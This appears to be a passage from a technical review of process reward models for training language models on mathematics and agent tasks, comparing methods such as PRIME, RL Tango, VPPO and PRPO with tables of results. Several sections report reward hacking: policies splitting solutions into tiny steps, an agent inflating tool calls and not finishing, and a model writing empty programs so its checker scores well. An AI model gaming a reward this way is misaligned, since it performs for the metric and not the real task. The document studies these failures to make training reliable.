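| Llama 3.2 1B | 27.9 | 34.0 | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 | 4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.0 | 38.3 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10.3 |

The IPVRM was much better at finding errors, especially with small models, but in best-of-N selection it led by 3.0 points for the smallest Qwen model and by at most 0.4 for the others. This pattern fits the objection, since the original training already constrains the total that matters for choosing a solution. But the solutions in ProcessBench also look different from the PRMs' training data, so some of the improvement may come from handling unfamiliar formatting better.

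The gains in policy training were smaller, and negligible for the Llama models. PRIME also did slightly worse than outcomes alone on both Llama models, so its advantage on Qwen models may not hold for other models.

### When updating makes the reward worse

Training a reward model on the current policy's solutions can damage it. When Gao and colleagues simply kept training their IPVRM on solutions from a Llama 3.2 1B policy, its accuracy soon fell to near chance. The policy then did worse than one trained with a frozen IPVRM.

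They attribute the collapse to unbalanced labels. If nearly all solutions to a problem are wrong, a reward model can get a low loss by scoring everything low. To counter this, they weight each correct solution by the share of wrong ones and each wrong solution by the share of correct ones. If one solution in five is correct, it gets a weight of 0.8 and the four wrong ones get 0.2 each, so the correct and wrong solutions have equal total weight. They also adjust the loss for how often the policy solves each problem. PRIME's filter addresses the same imbalance by removing the most unbalanced problems.

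For Qwen3-0.6B, this balancing helped more than the new way of training the PRM. With the same kind of policy update, replacing the implicit PRM with an unbalanced IPVRM raised average accuracy from 14.7% to 15.4%, and balancing then raised it to 16.7%.

The reference model can also go out of date. Gao and colleagues got better results when they used the current policy, instead of the policy's starting model, as the reference for scoring the extra tokens. Average accuracy rose from 15.2% to 16.7% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 3.8% to 4.8% for Llama 3.2 1B. They explain that a fixed reference makes the estimates noisier as the policy moves away from it.

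The ideal case suggests another problem with a fixed reference, at least for the original implicit PRM. Suppose the PRM learns from unlimited solutions by the current policy $\pi$, while the reference model stays fixed. If $\beta$ is small, the best trained model is roughly the current policy restricted to its correct solutions, and a token's score becomes

$$\beta\log\frac{V^{\pi}(\text{after})}{V^{\pi}(\text{before})} + \beta\log\frac{\pi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}.$$

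The first term is the token's progress under the current policy. The second rewards any token that the policy now writes more often than the reference model does, whether or not it helps. Using the current policy as the reference removes the second term. But PRIME (Cui et al.) found similar training rewards with both choices of reference, so the effect may be small in practice.

### Is a current reward a correct step reward?

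The rising accuracy of PRIME's updated PRM came from comparing complete solutions, so it can't show whether the step scores are right.

Gao and colleagues tested token scores more directly. They cut solutions to MATH-500 problems at random points, took the five most likely next tokens and had the policy finish the solution once from each. Across 2,500 completions, the correlation between the chosen token's score and whether the answer was correct was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. The value of the whole prefix was more informative, ranking a successful completion above a failed one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

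The low correlation is weaker evidence against the token scores than it seems. If a typical token changes the chance of success by one percentage point, even a perfectly accurate score would have a correlation of about 0.02 with the result of a single completion. It would take many completions per token to tell accurate scores from useless ones. Gao and colleagues treat the scores as local signals that steer the policy toward what the reward model prefers, not as estimates of long-term success. Such a signal can help training even if it doesn't judge the step correctly.

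Training on final answers also can't make a PRM recognize every faulty step. If the policy learns to correct its own subtraction errors, solutions containing such an error will often still reach the right answer. Training the PRM on those solutions will raise its score for the faulty step, just as fresh completions from the policy would raise the step's label.

### A step judge trained beside the policy

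*RL Tango* (2025) replaces the probability ratios with a language model that writes a judgment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. This judge is also trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward when its verdict matches the answer checker's result and a smaller one for following the required format. The training uses no labels for whether individual steps are correct.

The policy was a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the judge started from Qwen2.5-7B, which is weaker at mathematics. After 40 updates to prepare the judge, training alternated between three policy updates and one judge update. The policy received an outcome reward and a step reward. The step reward's weight fell from 0.1 to 0.001 during training to limit reward hacking.

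After 200 policy updates with the GRPO algorithm, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 46.1%, compared with 37.0% for training on outcomes alone. On MATH-500, the policy matched the outcome-only policy's final accuracy after 60 updates, though this count leaves out the work of training and running the judge. After 300 updates, the average was 49.5%, compared with 44.8% for a reproduction of PRIME. The judges in these two methods differ in how they score and how they learn, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

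The judge also improved at finding errors, with an average F1 of 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a related model without this training. Training on verdicts can therefore teach a model something about steps, perhaps because checking the steps helps it reach the right verdict. But the reward for a correct verdict is the same however the judge marks the steps, so the objection of Gao and colleagues applies too. The judge could reach the right verdict by solving the problem itself and comparing the answers, and still mark the wrong step.

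To measure the step judgments during training, *RL Tango* used a simple task with known step labels, in which a model had to join the last letters of the words in a list. The judge's step accuracy rose even though only its verdicts earned rewards. The judge soon stopped improving when the policy was held fixed. With a fixed judge, the policy made no progress for 20 updates and ended below a policy trained on outcomes alone.

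This task is unusually well suited to updating process rewards from final answers, because a single wrong letter makes the final answer wrong, so judgments of the steps nearly always agree with the verdict on the answer. The frozen judge was also inaccurate from the start, so its failure shows the harm a bad reward can do but isn't evidence that an accurate reward went stale.

An up-to-date judge can still reward the wrong habits if the reward rule is flawed. Tango gives each step a reward of +1 or −1, divided by the number of steps, to avoid favoring long solutions. It then subtracts the average reward of all steps in the group, divides by their standard deviation and adds up the results. Suppose a group has one solution with two steps and one with ten, and the judge approves every step. Each step earns 0.5 in the short solution and 0.1 in the long one, so the average is 0.167. The first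 token of the short solution then gets an advantage of +4.5, and the first token of the long one gets −4.5. The rule therefore favors solutions with fewer steps, and a better judge would not change that. Rahman and colleagues saw a policy put its whole solution into one step under a similar rule. Tango reduces the weight of the step reward over training, which limits the effect.

The paper also argues that sampling the judgments at random makes the reward harder to exploit. Sampling makes each reward less predictable but leaves the average unchanged, so a policy can still learn to write steps that the judge usually overrates.

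Joint training also led the judge to label everything incorrect, because most solutions were wrong early in training. Giving the rarer label more weight prevented this collapse, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Evidence from judges of whole solutions

Two 2026 studies train a single model both to solve problems and to judge solutions. They compare current judges with outdated ones, but the judges don't score steps, so the studies provide only indirect evidence about PRMs.

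*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B without giving it any correct answers. The model writes many solutions to a problem, and its confidence is the share that reach the most common answer. If this share is at least 60%, that answer becomes the label for training both the solver and the checker. If it is below 40%, the checker tests the leading answers, and the most common one that passes becomes the label. Between 40% and 60%, the most common answer is used to train only the solver.

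Freezing the checker reduced accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition from 18.2% to 9.8%. The chance of at least one correct answer in 16 attempts fell from 47.0% to 28.8%. The frozen checker's error rate rose above 35% as training continued, while the updated checker's fell. This suggests that the frozen checker became less suited to the solver's new answers. But the updated checker also received more training in checking, which might have helped even on old answers.

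*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations more clearly. Its model writes programs and scores them in pairs, and hidden tests determine which programs are correct. One version practiced checking programs it had just written, while another practiced on programs the starting model had written before training. Both versions learned to check, but the one that practiced on its current programs did better on all three programming benchmarks.

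Singh and colleagues also found two ways in which joint training can collapse. In one, the checker gives every program a score near 0.5. Scores run from 0 to 1, so this score is never off by much more than 0.5 and earns about half of the full reward whatever the correct value is. They prevent this by rewarding only scores within 0.2 of the correct value. Even without this rule, a checker with useful information would earn more on average by giving scores closer to 0 or 1, so this collapse is probably most likely when the checker is close to guessing.

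In the other collapse, the model starts writing empty or obviously wrong programs. These are easy to identify as wrong, so the checker gets high rewards on pairs in which both programs fail. The solver's own reward does little to prevent this on hard problems, because when all its programs fail, they all receive zero, and an empty program scores the same as a serious attempt. The checker's accuracy could therefore rise while the model became worse at programming. Singh and colleagues prevent this by training the checker only on pairs with at least one correct program.

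### How both models can learn the same error

Joint training is riskiest when the labels also come from the models. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. Under Li and colleagues' rule, the wrong answer becomes the label, so the solver earns a reward for giving it and the checker for accepting it. With the idealized update used earlier and $\eta = 1$, the solver's answers change as follows.

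| Update | Wrong answer | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After one | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| After two | 92% | 6% | 2% |

The two roles now agree more often, and each new batch of labels seems to confirm the previous one. Updating more often would only speed this up.

When Li and colleagues relied on majority answers alone, the accuracy of the rewards dropped to about 40% late in training, as the solver became confident in wrong answers. With their checker, it stayed near 80%. The checker helps most on problems where the solver is unsure, but where the solver is confidently wrong, the checker learns from the same wrong label.

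PRIME and Tango use known answers, which prevents the policy and the judge from agreeing on a wrong final answer. The two models can still share errors about steps. Suppose a useless phrase happens to appear more often in correct solutions. The judge learns to give it a high score, the policy writes it more often, and the next batch contains more correct solutions with the phrase. Once the phrase is just as common in wrong solutions, the answer labels no longer support the high score, and further training should lower it. A step that always accompanies correct answers could keep its high score indefinitely, even if it contains an error that the policy always corrects.

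## Can a fixed process reward model be used more safely?

Updating a PRM takes compute and can go wrong, so some researchers keep the PRM fixed and limit its influence on the policy. Choudhury's penalty for moving away from the previous policy is one such limit. The methods below instead change how step scores enter the reward. They can help only on problems where the final result can be scored reliably.

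### Fading out the step reward

If a policy takes time to learn to exploit a step reward, a developer can use that reward early in training and then remove it. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) tested this on an agent that edits movie trailers. Three of its task types involve choosing, ordering and trimming shots. A fourth, Fine Cut, is much longer and involves adding sound and transitions.

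A language model judges each turn three times with a score of −1, 0 or +1, and the average is the step reward. The experiment therefore tests the safeguard but not rollout-derived labels. Turn $t$ of attempt $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\, A_{i,t}^{\text{proc}}.$$

The outcome part compares the attempt's final score with those of other attempts at the same task. The process part compares the turn's score with those attempts' scores at the same turn number. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.5 until update 20, then falls to zero at update 30, following $0.5\,(1-(u-20)/10)^3$ at update $u$.

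Suppose a turn in a failed attempt has an outcome part of −0.5 and a process part of +1.2. Before the fade, its advantage is +0.1, so the turn becomes more likely. At update 25, $\lambda$ is 0.0625 and the advantage is −0.425, so the turn becomes less likely.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates and tested it on 81 tasks from films left out of training.

| Training | First three task types | Fine Cut | All tasks | Attempts that ran out of budget |
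|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.388 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 1.5% |
| Outcome reward alone | 0.559 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.3% |
| Step reward with constant weight | about 0.41 | 0.239 | 0.334 | 44.1% |
| Step reward faded to zero | 0.568 | 0.293 | 0.447 | 6.2% |

With a constant weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The agent made 166 tool calls per task, compared with 52 after training on outcomes alone, and often stopped before submitting anything. The scoring rules may explain this, even if the judge applies them correctly. The judge gives +1 for useful new information and 0 for routine file operations. If it counts writing the answer file as routine, and the agent does this in one of eight attempts while inspecting new footage in the other seven, the process part for that turn is about −2.5, which discourages the agent from finishing.

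Fading the weight prevented most of this damage. The difference between 0.568 and 0.559 is too small to count as an improvement, so nearly all the benefit over outcome rewards came from Fine Cut. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long attempts mix good and bad turns, which an outcome reward doesn't separate. In the untrained agent's attempts at Fine Cut, the judge rated 17% of turns good and 36% bad. In the other task types, only 9% to 12% of turns were bad.

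The faded run started from the constant-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the comparison is fairly clean. But Zhao and colleagues chose when to fade after seeing the constant-weight run go wrong, and they trained only one policy per method. A developer with a new task wouldn't know when to fade. *From Sufficiency to Reflection* (2025), which trained a model to answer questions from retrieved documents, found that a linear fade did worst of the schedules it compared. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.35 points, perhaps because the extra reward disappeared too early.

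Fading keeps the judge's errors out of later updates, but it doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. The policy trained with fading still made nearly twice as many tool calls as the outcome-only policy.

### Using the PRM only to locate the first error

*Save the Good Prefix* limits the PRM to a single decision. Its method, Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), first checks the final answer, and uses the PRM only if that answer is wrong. The first step that the PRM scores below 0.8 then counts as the first error. Each token gets the reward

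$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\ 0.5 & \text{if the answer is wrong and the token comes before the first error,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

VPPO averages these rewards within each solution, then across the group of solutions to the same problem, and subtracts the group average from every token's reward.

For example, suppose the PRM scores the baker's four steps 0.95, 0.92, 0.30 and 0.10, and the steps are equally long. The first two steps get 0.5 and the last two get 0, so the solution averages 0.25. If the group contains one correct solution and three like this one, the group average is 0.4375. The sound steps then get +0.06 and the others −0.44, whereas training on outcomes alone would penalize all four equally. If every solution in the group fails this way, the values are +0.25 and −0.25, while an outcome reward would provide no signal.

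The paper proves that this can greatly reduce the number of training samples needed on hard problems. The proof treats a problem as a tree with $H$ steps, two options at each step and a single correct path. Training on outcomes alone needs at least on the order of $2^H/H$ samples, while VPPO needs roughly $H$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the PRM always locates the first error correctly.

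The policy gains little from inflated scores under this rule. Raising a step's score from 0.85 to 0.99 changes nothing, and a wrong solution can earn at most half as much as a correct one. Mixed, one of the methods in the comparison, instead gives the average step score a weight of 0.8 and correctness a weight of 0.2. A wrong solution with an average step score of 0.95 then earns 0.76, more than the 0.72 for a correct solution with an average of 0.65.

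The policy still exploited the reward by splitting its work into tiny steps, as in the runs of Rahman and colleagues, so that more text came before the first error. VPPO therefore gives no reward for the last tokens of the sound prefix, leaving out as many as the problem statement contains. This raised average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base from 34.4% to 35.4%.

The next table gives average accuracy in percent over eight mathematics benchmarks. VPPO doesn't divide advantages by their standard deviation, so the fairest baseline is outcome training without this division. RTS rewards a wrong solution for the share of its steps before the first error.

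| Policy | Outcome alone | Outcome alone, no division | Mixed | RTS | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 34.0 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 37.0 | 35.2 | 35.0 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 43.6 | 39.8 | 43.1 | 44.8 |

VPPO beat the fairest baseline by only 1.0 to 1.3 points. The paper gives that baseline as 43.3 for Qwen3-4B, but the baseline's eight scores average 43.6. For the 8B model, about three quarters of the gain came from a single competition. VPPO beat Mixed by more, 2.8 to 5.0 points. The comparison with RTS is less informative because, with the constants listed in the paper, RTS never gives a wrong solution a reward above 0.00005.

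### When the PRM flags the wrong step

VPPO still depends on where the PRM places the first error. On 1,700 ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, the PRM located the first error correctly in 63.2% of cases, placed it too early in 25.0% and too late in 7.3%, and found no error in 4.5%. An early flag or a missed error only withholds the extra reward from sound steps, which outcome training doesn't reward either. A late flag does more harm, because VPPO then rewards a faulty step.

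A weak completer's labels, which underrate sound steps, should therefore do less harm here than a strong completer's, which overrate faulty ones. The VPPO runs don't test this, because their PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, was trained on judge-filtered labels.

Late flags matter most on problems that the policy never solves, because wrong solutions are then compared only with each other. Suppose two wrong ten-step solutions both contain an error in step 2, and the PRM flags the first at step 2 and the second at step 8. Ignoring the trimming, their average rewards are 0.05 and 0.35, and the group average is 0.20. Steps 2 to 7 of the second solution then each get +0.30, although step 2 is wrong, so the policy can still be rewarded for errors that the PRM misses.

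*Cliff* (Han, Wang et al., 2026) reduces this incentive by giving the sound prefix no positive reward, only exempting it from the penalty for the wrong answer, before centering the values within the group. It replaces the PRM with a language model and uses that model's judgments only if the model has solved the problem correctly itself. Even with a correct reference solution, Qwen3-32B placed the first error within one sentence of where humans placed it only 57% of the time.

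A single dividing line also can't represent a solution that changes its answer several times, as *Know When to Stop* (2026) points out. If a model makes an error, corrects it and then makes another, VPPO penalizes the correction along with both errors.

### Shifting the scores toward the final result

*PRPO* keeps all the step scores but adds the same amount to every score in a solution, depending on its final result. It first splits the solution at up to five points where the policy was especially uncertain about the next token. The PRM gives each segment a score $r_t$ between 0 and 1, and every token in the segment gets the advantage

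$$A_t = \frac{r_t - 0.5}{0.289} + (R - \bar R).$$

The constants 0.5 and 0.289 are the mean and standard deviation of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, apart from a penalty for long solutions, and $\bar R$ is the average of $R$ over the group.

The next table shows what happens if the PRM ranks two segments the wrong way round and half the group's answers are correct.

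| Segment | PRM score | Before the shift | In a correct solution | In a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.6 | +0.35 | +1.35 | −0.65 |
| Faulty | 0.9 | +1.38 | +2.38 | +0.38 |

The shift changes the overall level but leaves the gap between the segments at 1.04. In the wrong solution, the update makes the faulty segment more likely and the sound one less likely.

*SAPD* (2026) similarly divides the scoring error on an unfamiliar prefix into an offset shared by all possible responses and an error specific to each response. Shifting all the scores by the same amount can correct only the offset.

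PRPO's shift may not make a wrong solution's advantages negative. If half the answers are correct, a segment of a wrong solution still gets a positive advantage when its score is above 0.79. If seven of eight answers are wrong, the threshold falls to 0.57. If all eight are wrong, the shift is zero and the PRM alone determines the update. PRPO, like VPPO, therefore offers the least protection on the hardest problems.

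The paper tested PRPO on MATH-500, with the following percent accuracies.

| Policy | Outcome alone | Outcome plus average step score | PURE | PRPO | PRPO plus average step score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61.2 | 64.0 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.8 | 71.0 | 71.4 | 72.0 | 70.6 |

PRPO gained 3.2 and 2.2 points over outcome rewards, but its lead over PURE was at most 0.6 points, which could easily be chance with 500 problems. Early stopping also made the smaller model's training unequal, ending its outcome-only run at epoch 2 and its PRPO run at epoch 8.

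Other runs show that the shift doesn't reliably prevent collapse. The 1.5B model's accuracy was 29.8% when *PRPO* divided solutions into equal segments instead of splitting them at uncertain tokens, and 2.4% when it split them randomly. The paper suggests that these segments mixed correct and incorrect reasoning, so any reward for a segment was partly wrong.

Another run replaced the constants with the mean and standard deviation of the current PRM scores. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped to nearly zero from the sixth epoch. As a policy improves, its scores can cluster near the top of the range. If they average 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a sound segment scored 0.89 gets −2, whereas the fixed constants would give it +1.35. A PRM can therefore penalize good work without having become less accurate.

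### Did the reward models stay accurate?

None of the studies of fading, VPPO and PRPO tracked the accuracy of the PRM or judge as the policy changed. *Save the Good Prefix* comes closest. It compares the PRM with OpenAI's o1 on 300 wrong solutions from the first three epochs of training. The two identified the same first error in 60.3% of solutions, and the PRM placed it later than o1 did in 9.3%. But the sample combines the three epochs, so it can't show whether accuracy fell between them.

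Better final results therefore don't show that these methods solved staleness. A PRM could become much less accurate without lowering the results if the safeguard had already removed most of its influence. In the faded run, for instance, the judge's accuracy after update 30 didn't affect training.

Measuring accuracy during training is easier for rewards that score final answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compared its reward with the answer key on all 25,600 answers the policy wrote during a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. By contrast, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a reward based on majority votes that kept rising while its accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps.

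Step scores require the kind of checkpoint labeling described earlier. For VPPO, marking the first error in 200 wrong solutions from each of the five training epochs would probably reveal a rise in late flags from 7% to 15%.
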